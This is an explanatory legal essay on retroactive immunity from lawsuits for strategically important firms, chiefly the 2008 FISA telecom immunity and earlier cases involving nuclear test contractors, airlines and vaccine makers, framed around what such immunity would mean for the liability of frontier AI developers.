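# Retroactive legal immunity for strategically important firms and what it implies for AI liability

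## What does it mean to protect a firm from lawsuits after the fact?

Retroactive legal immunity is a rule that bars claims against a person or firm over conduct that predates it, including lawsuits already filed. Governments rarely grant it. The United States Congress has granted it to telephone companies that helped with secret surveillance, to gun makers, and to contractors that worked on nuclear weapons tests. More often, Congress has promised protection in advance, for instance to vaccine makers and operators of nuclear power plants. The usual beneficiary is a *strategically important firm*, meaning one that a government treats as hard to replace for defence, security or essential supply. *National-interest pleading* is the argument that such a firm should escape liability because the nation's security or economic strength depends on it.

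Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could make the same argument. Many proposals for keeping them careful rely on the threat of lawsuits, and that threat weakens if a company expects the government to cancel those lawsuits after a disaster.

### Injury law and its aims

A *tort* is a wrongful act or omission that harms someone's person or property. Tort law lets the injured person claim money from whoever caused the harm. In the United States, most of it is state law, and judges built much of it case by case. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing, gives the standard test for negligence, a common tort. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the claimant an injury the law recognises. Causation can be hard to prove.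 The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and it must follow directly enough from the breach, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen it.

Under *strict liability*, a defendant can be liable no matter how careful it was. The main example is product liability, where a person hurt by a defective product has to show that a commercial seller sold it, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused the injury. Courts justify this partly because a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can. Strict liability spread from the 1960s and made it much easier for injured people to recover damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). From the 1980s, many states passed laws that limit recovery again.

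Tort law aims mainly to compensate victims and deter carelessness, though in extreme cases courts can also award punitive damages to punish the wrongdoer. It deters firms by making them pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a $2 million test would halve a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs other people $1 billion. The test avoids $5 million of expected harm, so a firm that expects to pay for the accident buys it. A firm that expects to pay nothing saves $2 million by skipping the test, unless a regulator, a customer or its managers' scruples prevent it. The legitimate argument for immunity is that the threat of liability can also stop people from doing useful but risky things, such as treating patients in an epidemic.

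### Seven forms of protection

Suppose a bad batch of a water treatment chemical injures 2,000 people, each with a sound claim for $500,000. The company that made it faces $1 billion in claims and has $300 million of liability insurance and $4 billion of other assets. Without immunity, the insurer pays $300 million, the company pays $700 million, and the victims collect after some years and substantial legal fees.

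*Immunity* bars the claims whatever their merits. The 2,000 people are paid nothing, and they bear the loss themselves or pass part of it to health insurers and public programmes. The company keeps its $700 million and its legal budget, because retroactive immunity also protects it from the cost of litigation (Liu, 2008, *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008*). It can still lose customers and licences, and it still faces any fines or prosecutions the statute leaves in place. Grants of immunity often have exceptions. The PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects suppliers of medical products in a public health emergency, does not cover intentional misconduct, so under a similar rule a company that knowingly shipped the bad batch could still owe the full amount.

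A *liability cap* limits what the firm must pay. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress capped the airlines' liability at the limits of their existing insurance. The same rule here would cost the insurer $300 million and give each victim 30 cents on the dollar, leaving $700 million unpaid unless somebody else covers it. The company would lose only its premiums, even if the batch had injured 20,000 people. A firm is in much the same position without any statute if the harm it causes exceeds everything it owns. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof*. Because it can't pay the damages a court could award, the law does not fully deter it.

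Under *indemnity*, the lawsuit goes ahead, but the government has promised to pay the company's damages. The victims sue, prove their case and receive the whole $1 billion, mostly from taxpayers, as long as the promise holds and has no ceiling. The company still goes through the trial, where its internal documents become evidence, and pays any share of the damages that the contract leaves with it.

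Under *substitution* the victims must sue the government instead. Congress did this in 1976, when it wanted manufacturers to produce a swine flu vaccine quickly. Taxpayers pay the claims that succeed, but special rules govern suits against the state, so a person with a good claim against the company may have none against the government. The company's remaining liability depends on whether the government can recover the money from it afterwards. The 1976 law allowed that in specified circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020). If the government has a strong right of recovery, the chemical company could still end up owing the $1 billion, but to the government instead of the victims.

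A *no-fault fund* pays people who show that the product injured them, without proof that anyone was careless. If 2,000 victims have $1 billion in losses and the fund pays each of them $300,000, they collect $600 million fairly quickly and go without the other $400 million, which is often the part for pain and suffering. The money can come from the Treasury, a tax on the product or the firms themselves, and a company that pays in has some financial reason to prevent injuries. A fund protects the company only to the extent that it replaces lawsuits. State workers' compensation schemes, which date from the early 1900s, replace nearly all suits by employees against their employers. Under the federal scheme for childhood vaccines, people must apply to the fund first and can bring a restricted lawsuit afterwards.

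A compensation fund that replaces the courts makes no finding of fault, so it also produces no account of what went wrong. Grey (2025) observes in *Removing Torts* that the fund for victims of 11 September took away a significant means of investigating the attacks. A national commission later investigated them, but none of its forty-one recommendations dealt specifically with the airline industry's failures.

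*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it can end a claim even if the federal law never mentions the firm. Suppose a federal statute fixes the warning label on the chemical and forbids the states to require anything different. Claims that the warning was inadequate, say $800 million of the total, then fail. Claims that the batch was contaminated survive, and the insurer covers that $200 million. The parties in such cases dispute scope, because a federal statute can displace all of the state law or only part of it. The company still answers to the federal regulator. Every federal immunity from state injury claims works through preemption, but the separate name is useful when a claim fails as a by-product of a federal rule about something else, such as labels.

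A *safe harbour* protects a company only if it meets certain conditions. If the company proves that it ran the tests the statute requires, it pays nothing and the victims get nothing. If it skipped one, it faces the full $1 billion. The company therefore has a strong incentive to take every precaution on the list, but none to take a precaution the drafters left out. The SAFETY Act of 2002 is similar in part. It limits the liability of sellers of certain anti-terrorism technologies and, under specified conditions, has courts presume that the government contractor defence applies to them.

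Actual statutes mix these forms. The law that capped the airlines' liability in 2001 also created the victims' fund and gave the carriers $5 billion in direct aid. The PREP Act combines immunity, preemption of state law and a fund that pays medical expenses, lost income and death benefits, within limits.

### Before the harm or after it

*Prospective immunity* is announced in advance and covers only later conduct or injuries. The legislature can ask for something in return, such as a safety standard, and people who might be hurt can, at least in theory, avoid the product or buy insurance. *Retroactive immunity* is granted after the conduct is over. It cannot make the firm less careful on the day of the accident, so a defender can say that it only moves money from one group to another.

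Granting a firm retroactive immunity also signals to other firms how they might be treated in the next case, whether or not the legislature intends it to. In the 2008 debate over immunity for the telephone companies, both sides made arguments about future conduct. Senator Russ Feingold called the proposal a "get out of jail free" card that would set a terrible precedent, while supporters argued that without protection the companies would not cooperate the next time the government asked.

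Retroactive grants also differ in how far the claims have progressed. In the chemical company example, suppose that on the day Congress acts, 500 of the injured have not yet sued, 1,400 have suits pending, and 100 have won final judgments totaling $50 million.

Ending the claims of the 500 people is the least conspicuous step, because none of them has gone to court and some may not yet know what made them ill. The cap on airlines' liability for the September 11 attacks was of this type, since Congress passed it eleven days after the attacks.

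Pending suits differ because the 1,400 plaintiffs have already paid lawyers, and judges may have ruled on parts of their cases. American courts presume that a new civil statute does not apply retroactively unless Congress has clearly provided for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation* (2026) explains, so these laws cover pending suits explicitly. The U.S. Congress's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005), which shields gun makers and sellers from many suits over the criminal misuse of their products, provides that pending actions "shall be immediately dismissed". The telephone law (U.S. Congress, 2008) applies to any action "pending on or filed after" the date of its enactment.

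Congress cannot undo the 100 final judgments. The Supreme Court held in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) that a statute may not require federal courts to reopen their final judgments. A judgment still under appeal does not count as final. Immunity in this example would therefore cancel $950 million of claims and leave $50 million in place, and which victims could still collect would depend on how quickly their cases moved through the courts.

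Some laws fall between the two kinds because they are passed after a firm sells a product but before the product causes an injury. For example, a firm might sell an aircraft in 1970, Congress might limit lawsuits over old aircraft in 1994, and the aircraft might crash in 1996.

### Who gets protection, and on what argument

Whether a firm is strategically important depends on how a government sees it, not on size alone. A small supplier with the only working production line can qualify when a large retailer does not.

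Appeals to the national interest usually combine three factual claims, that the country needs what the firm supplies, that liability would interrupt the supply, and that no cheaper remedy would do. These claims can go largely untested, as the airlines' plea in 2001 shows. One congressman called the industry "a vital segment of our national economy", and hardly anyone disputed that. But Grey finds that Congress accepted the claims about liability at face value, without really investigating what the lawsuits would do to the carriers, and that it did not consider alternatives such as bankruptcy. Bankruptcy can wipe out a company's shareholders while its aircraft keep flying, so preserving an essential service may not require protecting the firm's current owners.

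An industry can win immunity from lawsuits without being seen as strategically important. Congress shielded gun makers in 2005, though legislators did not regard them as critical in the way they regarded hospitals in a pandemic or airlines after a terrorist attack. The gun makers' supporters argued mainly that it was unfair to hold a lawful business responsible for other people's crimes, and that the suits threatened to ruin it. The law is still relevant here because it shows that Congress can end pending suits against a whole industry.

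Timing is easy to overlook when these laws are listed together. The Congressional Research Service catalogue, for instance, covers the vaccine, airline and gun statutes without sorting them by timing. The telephone law of 2008 was retroactive because it ended lawsuits over surveillance that had already happened. The main vaccine and nuclear schemes, which people often group with it, were mostly prospective because the firms and the public knew the terms before most of the injuries they cover occurred.

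| Who got protection, and when | Form | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone companies (2008) | Immunity, if the Attorney General certifies the case | Retroactive, including pending suits |
| Gun makers and sellers (2005) | Immunity with exceptions | Both; includes pending suits |
| Nuclear weapons test contractors (1984) | Substitution | Retroactive, including pending suits |
| Airlines after 11 September (2001) | Liability cap, with a no-fault fund | Retroactive, eleven days after the harm |
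| Makers of small aircraft (1994) | Immunity once an aircraft reaches a set age | Mixed: covers old sales, spares pending suits |
| Swine flu vaccine makers (1976) | Substitution, with a government right of recovery | Prospective |
| Childhood vaccine makers (1986) | No-fault fund first, then a restricted right to sue | Mostly prospective |
| Suppliers of emergency medical products (2005) | Immunity and preemption, with a fund | Mostly prospective |
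| Nuclear power operators (1957) | Liability cap, with indemnity in the early decades | Mostly prospective |
| Sellers of anti-terrorism technology (2002) | Liability cap and safe harbour | Prospective |
| Firms obeying Defense Production Act orders (1950) | Immunity for acts that result from compliance | Prospective |
| Pesticide makers | Preemption, where courts accept the argument | The statute is older than the suits, but a ruling reaches pending ones |

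## How did Congress end the lawsuits against telephone companies in 2008?

The surveillance that led to the lawsuits against telephone companies began shortly after 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to monitor some calls and emails between the United States and other countries without warrants.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) appeared to forbid this. Congress had passed it after Senate investigators found that the government had spied on its own citizens. The law created a special court to approve surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. A company that helped with surveillance was immune from suit if it had a court order, or a written certification from the Attorney General or certain other officials that the law required no warrant and that all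 statutory requirements had been met. Customers could sue a company that helped without either document.

The Bush administration argued that the president's constitutional powers and the military force resolution Congress passed in September 2001 allowed the surveillance anyway. The programme ran outside FISA until January 2007, when the government placed it under the special court.

### From a newspaper report to forty lawsuits

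On 16 December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless surveillance, and Bush confirmed it the next day. Customers began suing in January 2006. The best-known case was *Hepting v. AT&T*, in which Tash Hepting and other residential customers alleged that AT&T had given the NSA direct access to nearly all the communications passing through its domestic network. Some of their evidence came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who described equipment in San Francisco that copied internet traffic and sent it to a locked room.

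The customers had not sued the government, but it joined the case to ask for dismissal. It invoked the *state secrets privilege*, a judge-made rule that lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. Sometimes the privilege excludes only certain documents, but it can also end the suit, as when the Supreme Court refused in 1876 to hear a claim over a secret contract for spying.

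On 20 July 2006, Judge Vaughn Walker of the federal district court in San Francisco refused to dismiss *Hepting*. He reasoned that the programme's existence was no longer a secret because the government and AT&T had both made public statements about it. Liu notes that Walker left open whether the privilege would later block particular evidence or even end the case. Walker allowed an immediate appeal but would not pause the proceedings during the appeal.

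In August 2006 a judicial panel moved the similar cases from around the country to Walker's court, which had more than forty suits by October 2007. The customers typically alleged violations of the Constitution and federal statutes, and many added state claims such as breach of contract and invasion of privacy. Walker later set out the history of the cases in *In Re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009).

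Several state public utility commissions also opened investigations into whether the companies had broken state privacy rules, and the federal government sued officials in five states to stop the investigations. In July 2007 Walker held that neither the Constitution's rule of federal supremacy nor the federal power over foreign affairs blocked them.

### Why the Senate Intelligence Committee favoured immunity

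In April 2007 the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, asked Congress to update FISA and to protect companies that had helped the government. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved a bill with retroactive immunity on 18 October 2007, by 13 votes to 2, and gave its reasons in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007).

The committee's main finding was that the companies had acted in good faith. Its members had read the letters that officials sent to the companies at regular intervals after September 2001. Officials wrote in every letter that the President had authorised the activities, and in all but one that the Attorney General had determined them to be lawful. The exception, which covered less than sixty days, cited the President's own counsel instead. It probably dates from March 2004, when the Justice Department temporarily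 refused to certify the programme. The committee concluded that companies relying on such assurances in the aftermath of the attacks deserved protection from civil suits. It took no position on whether the programme itself was lawful.

The letters are good evidence that the companies had been told the programme was legal. They are weaker evidence that the companies were right to rely on them, because FISA already specified what a valid certification had to contain, and the companies had lawyers who could check the letters against it. At least one company, the regional telephone company Qwest, refused an NSA request for customer calling records, as *USA Today* reported in 2006.

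Intelligence agencies depend on the companies that run the network, and the committee also feared that firms facing large lawsuits "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests in the future". The suits together sought "hundreds of billions of dollars". Much of that sum came from the minimum damages that federal surveillance law sets per person. FISA's minimum is $1,000, so a class of 100 million customers could claim $100 billion without showing any actual loss.

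A third reason was that the companies could not defend themselves. Because the government treated the identity of its helpers as a state secret, a company with a valid court order could not produce it to prove its immunity. A company that had never helped the NSA could not say so either. Both could be stuck in litigation for years over facts that only the government was free to disclose.

The committee recognised the danger of granting immunity. Companies control access to their customers' communications, so they are well placed to insist on proper legal papers before helping the government, and fear of liability gives them a reason to do so. The committee therefore limited the immunity to a past programme with fixed dates and described it as a "one-time response to an unparalleled national experience". Companies would need to follow the statute to be protected in future.

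The administration withheld the presidential authorisations and the Justice Department's legal opinions from the committee until 9 October, nine days before the vote. Senator Bill Nelson complained that critical documents had arrived only 48 hours before the vote. His motion to remove the immunity failed by 3 votes to 12.

The senators who supported immunity disagreed about the surveillance. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's chairman, called the President's decision to bypass the special court misguided and wanted the administration, not the companies, to answer for it. Four Republicans, led by Senator Christopher Bond, believed the programme was legal and called the lawsuits frivolous.

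### How section 802 works

In March 2008 the House of Representatives removed retroactive immunity from the Senate's bill, but its leaders accepted a compromise in June. The Senate passed that version on 9 July, and Bush signed it the next day as the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. The immunity is in section 802.

The process starts when the Attorney General certifies to the court hearing a lawsuit that at least one of five grounds applies:

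1. The special FISA court ordered the company to help.
2. The company had a written certification of a kind that earlier law already recognised.
3. The company was following a government directive issued under FISA or the temporary surveillance law of 2007.
4. The company helped with a programme, designed to detect or prevent a terrorist attack, that the President authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007. The Attorney General, or the head or deputy head of an intelligence agency, must have told it in writing that the President had authorised the activity and that it had been determined to be lawful.
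5. The company did not provide the alleged help.

The first three grounds mainly let companies use protections they already had, and the fifth lets an uninvolved company out of the case. The fourth ground is the new retroactive immunity. It does not require that the programme was lawful, or that the company believed it was. It also does not specify who must have determined that the programme was lawful, so a letter relying on the President's counsel can qualify.

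The judge then reviews the certification and must accept it unless it lacks "substantial evidence". Courts often use this deferential test to review findings by federal agencies. The judge asks only whether a reasonable person could reach the Attorney General's conclusion from the evidence. The Senate's earlier bill provided an even weaker check, because it made no provision for the customers to submit anything. Under the final law, both sides can submit documents and arguments, but Liu points out that a judge might lawfully dismiss a case after looking only at the Attorney General's material.

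If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge must review the certification privately, without the customers or their lawyers. The published order may state whether the case is dismissed and describe the legal standards, but may not reveal which ground applied. A Verizon customer whose case was dismissed this way would not learn whether Verizon had helped the NSA.

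Only the Attorney General, or the deputy if the Attorney General delegates the task, can trigger the immunity by filing a certification, and the statute doesn't require either of them to do so. The companies' lawyers urged Walker to interpret it as requiring certification, but the Justice Department declined to support them and he rejected the argument. A company's protection thus depended on the executive branch, which had asked for its help. Liu warned in July 2008 that a new administration might decline to certify suits filed after it took office.

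Section 802 covers only civil actions and does not affect suits against the government. Section 803 prohibits state regulators from investigating whether companies helped the intelligence agencies, which removed another way for the public to learn what the companies had done. But Congress ordered the inspectors general of several agencies to review the programme, and they published an unclassified summary in July 2009.

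### The courts uphold the law

Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed a public certification and a secret one in September 2008. In the public one, he confirmed that the surveillance programme existed, denied the kind of "dragnet" the customers alleged, and said that every claim against the companies fell within at least one of the five grounds. The Obama administration kept the certifications in place after taking office in January 2009.

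Walker dismissed the suits in June 2009. He said section 802 appeared to be unique among immunity laws because it protected private parties from liability for past acts in which they had allegedly joined the government in violating constitutional rights, and because those parties could not invoke the immunity themselves.

Judge Walker took most seriously the argument that Congress had delegated too much power to the Attorney General. Congress may let officials fill in the details of a law, but it must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow. Section 802 lists what the Attorney General must certify but gives no guidance on when to do so. Walker called this a "close question" and upheld the law partly because its subject was narrow, it concerned national security, and the committee's report showed that Congress wanted these companies protected.

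The customers appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011), three judges upheld section 802 in thirty-three of the suits. They found the delegation question easier than Walker had, because the five grounds were themselves the intelligible principle and the Supreme Court had approved much vaguer standards, such as acting in the "public interest".

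The customers also argued that Congress had taken over the work of the courts, because review of the certification was too weak to mean anything. The appeals judges answered that courts had long applied the substantial evidence test and that Congress had not reopened any final judgment.

Due process guarantees fair procedures before the government takes someone's property. The judges assumed without deciding that a pending lawsuit counts as property, and they held that the customers had enough notice even though they could not see the secret evidence. The customers knew the five possible grounds, could argue against each, and had submitted hundreds of pages of public material. The judges also gave weight to national security, citing earlier cases in which courts had relied on classified evidence that one side could not see.

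The appeals judges never checked Walker's finding that the certifications had enough evidence behind them, because the customers did not appeal it. The judges read section 802 more broadly than Walker had. He believed that all of it applied only to the period after 11 September 2001, but they held that only the fourth ground is limited by date, and so they upheld the dismissal of claims about conduct going back to February 2001.

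Another group of customers argued that section 802 took their property without compensation. The Ninth Circuit rejected their case without deciding whether it had, because the plaintiffs had not asked for money, according to Justia's case summary, *McMurray, et al. v. Verizon Communications Inc., et al* (2011). In October 2012 the Supreme Court declined to hear the *Hepting* appeal, which ended the litigation against the companies.

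### Could the customers still sue the government?

Both courts relied on the point that victims could still sue the government. Walker wrote that the customers could proceed against government bodies and officials, "the primary actors in the alleged wiretapping activities". The Ninth Circuit judges held that Congress had only narrowed the set of possible defendants. Courts would have had serious constitutional doubts about a law that left people with no court to hear their claims. Two lawsuits tested whether suing the government could succeed.

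*Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Bush* looked like the stronger case. Al-Haramain was an Islamic charity with an office in Oregon. In 2004 the Treasury Department accidentally sent the charity's lawyers a classified document that, they said, showed the government had listened to their calls. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2007 that the document was a state secret and the plaintiffs could not use it. In July 2008 Walker held that FISA's procedure for handling sensitive evidence displaced the state secrets privilege, but that the plaintiffs first had to show from other evidence that they had been monitored. They did so with public statements by officials, and in March 2010 Walker ruled that the government had broken the law. He awarded two of the charity's lawyers $20,400 each, plus about $2.5 million in legal fees.

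The Ninth Circuit reversed the award in August 2012, eight months after it had upheld section 802 on the basis that suits against the government remained possible. People can sue the United States for money only when Congress clearly consents. FISA allows a person who was unlawfully monitored to claim damages from any "person" responsible, and the judges held that this word does not include the United States. It does include companies, so customers could have used the same provision against AT&T if Congress had not passed section 802.

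*Jewel v. NSA* lasted longer than *Hepting*. Carolyn Jewel and other AT&T customers, several of them plaintiffs in *Hepting*, sued the NSA and senior officials in September 2008, two months after section 802 became law. Walker dismissed the case in 2010 because he found the plaintiffs' grievance no different from any other citizen's. The Ninth Circuit revived it in December 2011, on the same day it ended *Hepting*. Judge Jeffrey White took over, and in February 2015 he ruled against the plaintiffs on their claim about the copying of internet traffic. He found that Klein, the former technician, could not know what happened to the data inside the locked room, and that a full defence would have required the government to reveal secrets.

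White ended the rest of the case in April 2019 for similar reasons. The plaintiffs could not prove from public evidence that the government had collected their communications, and the privilege barred them from using secret evidence. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2022, almost fourteen years after Jewel sued. Earlier that year, in *FBI v. Fazaga*, the Supreme Court had rejected the theory that had helped Al-Haramain, holding that FISA's procedure for sensitive evidence does not displace the state secrets privilege.

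The courts were right that Congress had left suits against the government formally open, but in these two cases such suits produced no damages and no lasting ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful. The customers might not have beaten the companies either, since the privilege could have blocked the same evidence. But they could no longer sue the companies, which, unlike the government, had no general immunity from claims for money.

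### What Congress could have done instead

Congress considered several ways of giving the companies less complete protection. The most developed was substitution, proposed by Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse, which would have made the government the defendant in place of the companies. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, explained it in the committee's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2008). Some of the customers' federal claims could be brought only against private parties, so simply swapping the defendant, as Congress had done for swine flu vaccines, would not have worked. The proposal would therefore have let customers rewrite their claims against the government, and it included the United States' explicit consent to be sued. It would also have made it easier to obtain evidence from the companies after they had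 left the case.

In 2012, Al-Haramain turned out to lack the government's consent to be sued. Substituting the government for the companies as defendant, with that consent, might not have rescued the plaintiffs in *Jewel*, whose main difficulty was secret evidence. But it would at least have prevented the government from being offered as the alternative defendant while keeping its own immunity.

The other proposals left the companies as defendants. The Congressional Research Service (2007) gives the committee vote count for the substitution bill, the Congressional Record (2008) gives the counts for the Senate votes of February 2008, and The Hill's *Amendments Restricting Telecom Immunity Knocked Down* gives those for July.

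| Proposal | Effect | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the immunity | Suits continue against the companies | 3–12 in the Intelligence Committee; 7–12 in the Judiciary Committee; 31–67 in the Senate in February 2008; 32–66 in July |
| Substitution (Specter and Whitehouse) | Suits continue against the government | 5–13 in the Judiciary Committee for Specter's bill; 30–68 in the Senate in February 2008 |
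| Constitutional test (Specter) | No dismissal if the court finds the surveillance unconstitutional | 37–61 in July 2008 |
| Delay (Bingaman) | No certification until 90 days after the inspectors general report | 42–56 in July 2008 |
| Reasonable belief test (Whitehouse) | The Attorney General must also certify that the company reasonably believed its conduct was lawful | Not adopted |

The Senate Judiciary Committee came closest to blocking immunity. It voted 12 to 7 against deleting the immunity, but that same afternoon it voted 10 to 9 for a replacement bill that left it out. The full Senate restored the immunity. Mark (2008) reported in *Telco Immunity Approved by Senate, Obama* that Barack Obama, then a senator running for president, voted for all three July amendments and then for the bill with the immunity intact. The Senate passed the bill 69 to 28.

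Whitehouse's proposal is the most revealing omission because the committee had justified immunity by the companies' good faith. The Senate neither asked the Attorney General to certify good faith in each case nor allowed a court to test it. Congress treated the letters as proof of good faith for every company that had received them.

### The best case on each side

The strongest argument for immunity is fairness. The government had asked for help in an emergency, assured the companies in writing that the request was legal, and then used secrecy to stop them from showing what it had told them. If the programme was unlawful, the officials who designed it bore most of the blame. Bond and his colleagues also argued that indemnifying the companies would not be enough, because taxpayers would have to pay and the lawsuits could still damage the companies' reputations and share prices and might expose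 intelligence methods.

Leahy replied that the law already treated the companies fairly, because FISA protected any company that had the required documents. Congress had written those rules so that companies would not have to guess whether a request was lawful. He also saw no emergency. Judges had procedures for handling classified evidence, and nobody had reported a leak from Walker's court. The companies were financially healthy, and even the suits' harshest critics expected years of appeals before anyone had to pay.

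The two sides disagreed most sharply about incentives. Supporters of immunity feared that companies would hesitate over lawful requests if Congress let the suits go on. Leahy thought the greater risk was that companies would stop questioning unlawful requests, because they would know Congress could later excuse them. Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that in the next crisis, a firm that received a request outside the statute would have to decide whether to cooperate "in the hope that they would later get immunity".

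The committee answered that a one-time grant of immunity with fixed dates would not change companies' future behaviour. That holds only if companies believe that Congress will not grant immunity again, and a committee cannot bind a later Congress. But Leahy's prediction depends on companies expecting another grant, and in 2008 the evidence for that was a single grant made under unusual pressure. Neither side offered data on how companies had behaved after earlier grants.

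The 2008 act weakened the argument about lawful requests because it allowed the government to compel help. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could direct companies to provide necessary assistance, with the government covering the expense and the companies protected from suit. A company's willingness to help still mattered for requests outside the statute, and it affected how quickly and fully the company complied with directives.

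### What the companies did afterwards

The public knows about later cooperation mostly from court documents that the government has released and from the NSA files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked in 2013. They contain examples of both resistance and enthusiasm. Before Congress granted the immunity, Yahoo refused to obey directives under the temporary 2007 law and challenged them in the special court. The government sought fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost its appeal in August 2008, a few weeks after section 802 took effect.

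Telephone companies seem to have objected less. Claire Eagan, a judge of the special court, wrote in August 2013 that no company ordered to hand over bulk telephone records had ever challenged such an order. One company did in early 2014, after the leaks, and lost. In 2015 the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported on NSA documents from 2003 to 2013 in which officials praised AT&T's "extreme willingness to help".

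These documents cover years before and after the 2008 act, so AT&T's willingness predates the immunity. Most of the known cooperation after 2008 was also under court orders or binding directives, which came with their own legal protection. A company would have had reason to comply with them whether or not Congress had ended the earlier lawsuits.

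## Which other firms have had claims against them cancelled, and do constitutions allow it?

Section 802's main effect was to end lawsuits that people had already filed. Congress had done much the same for nuclear weapons contractors in 1984 and for gun makers in 2005, although Judge Walker called section 802 unique. In 2001 Congress limited claims against the airlines. In 2002 it diverted claims over a vaccine preservative, then repealed that provision within three months. It has also turned down industries that asked for similar help.

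### Contractors at nuclear weapons tests

The United States set off 212 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1962, according to a law review note, *1985 Department of Defense Authorization Act*. The GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated in 1987 that nearly 200,000 Americans took part and that more than half of them received some radiation. Soldiers who later developed cancer had trouble suing the government, because the Supreme Court's *Feres* doctrine bars claims for injuries connected with military service. Many sued the firms and universities that had helped run the tests.

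Civilians also sued. Charles Hammond had watched several tests as a Defense Department employee and died of cancer. His widow, Mary Hammond, sued in Massachusetts in 1978, and in June 1984 she named the contractor EG&G as a defendant, alleging that it had failed to protect him from radiation.

Four months later Congress passed the Warner Amendment as part of a defence bill. The law allowed people to claim only against the United States for radiation injuries that test contractors had caused, "without regard to when the act or omission occurred". If the Attorney General certified that a suit fell under the amendment, the government took the contractor's place as defendant. It replaced EG&G in January 1985, and in March the court dismissed Hammond's case because she had not first filed a claim with a federal agency.

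This made the government the defendant in place of the contractors, which helped the victims only if the government could lose. The Federal Tort Claims Act makes the United States liable for its employees' negligence, but one of its exceptions, for "discretionary functions", bars damages for an official's policy judgement, even a bad one. Schwarzer (1985), in *In Re Consolidated US Atmospheric Testing Lit*, dealt with forty-three radiation suits together, substituted the government for the contractors, and then gave judgment for the government.

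The plaintiffs had argued that safety mistakes at the test sites were not policy. Schwarzer disagreed because the officer in charge could exceed the radiation limits if the aims of the test required it, so safety decisions involved weighing competing goals. He also relied on the *Feres* doctrine and the exceptions for combat and for injuries abroad. Anderson (1987) upheld the result for the Ninth Circuit in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation*. That court later held, too late to help the forty-three, that the exception for policy decisions did not excuse every mistake made at the tests.

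The Senate Armed Services Committee justified the amendment by saying that the weapons programme could not proceed without the contractors, and that they had neither ordered the tests nor chosen the dates. But the lawsuits did not threaten the contractors' survival, since most of their contracts already obliged the government to pay any damages and legal costs. The contractors instead complained to Congress that the suits brought bad publicity and took people away from research.

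Bownes (1986) observed in *Hammond v. United States* that the plaintiffs had previously enjoyed "the best of both possible worlds", because they could sue a defendant that had none of the government's defences and then collect from the Treasury. The amendment ended that arrangement, so the government probably saved the most money.

People who lived downwind of the Nevada test site had been no more successful when they sued the government directly. Judge Logan of the Tenth Circuit recorded that nearly 1,200 of them brought one case over some 500 deaths and injuries. A trial judge ruled for some of them in 1984, but the Tenth Circuit overturned those awards in 1987.

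Congress created a no-fault fund in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, six years after the Warner Amendment and twelve years after Mary Hammond first went to court. According to the Justice Department's summary of the programme, applicants need a diagnosis of a listed disease and evidence that they were in a listed place for long enough, but do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness. By August 2025 the department had approved 5,768 claims from people who took part in tests, or 59 percent of those it had decided in that group (*Awards to Date 08/25/2025*, 2025). The payments averaged about $73,000. A jury could have awarded more, but few plaintiffs could have proved that a particular cancer came from a particular test.

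The programme expired in 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 and raised the payments from $50,000 for downwind residents and $75,000 for test participants to $100,000 for both, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025). It also made new groups eligible, including people in New Mexico, where the first bomb exploded in 1945. The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that it had received over 67,000 claims since the revival, many from people who had waited more than sixty years. It had approved more than 14,000 claims and awarded over $1 billion.

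### Airlines and a vaccine preservative

Victims of the September 11 attacks did much better, because Congress created a fund for them in the same law that protected the airlines. The law limited claims against the airlines to their insurance, roughly $1.5 billion for each hijacked aircraft, but set no ceiling on the fund. The fund paid about $7 billion to some 5,560 people, and the families of those who died received a little over $2 million on average. Applicants had to give up the right to sue the airlines, and about 97 percent of the bereaved families did so. Fewer than a hundred families sued instead, and the last of them settled in 2011.

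In November 2001 Congress extended similar limits to aircraft manufacturers, airport owners, the owners of the World Trade Center and the City of New York. Once the airlines had a cap, everyone else the families might sue had a reason to ask for one, even though the argument that the country needed its airlines to keep flying hardly applied to the World Trade Center's owners.

A year later Congress protected a firm without paying anyone. Thimerosal is a mercury-based preservative that manufacturers used in some childhood vaccines. Parents who believed it had caused their children's autism sued Eli Lilly, which developed it. Claims against vaccine makers had to go to the vaccine injury fund first, but the parents argued that they could go straight to court because the maker of an ingredient was not a vaccine maker.

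In November 2002 House leaders added a clause to the Homeland Security Act that defined makers of vaccine ingredients as vaccine manufacturers. It applied to every pending case in which no court had entered judgment. Dick Armey, the House majority leader, told CBS News that he had put the clause in and called it a matter of national security, because the country would need the companies' vaccines after a germ weapons attack. This argument better supported protecting vaccine production than protecting the developer of a preservative.

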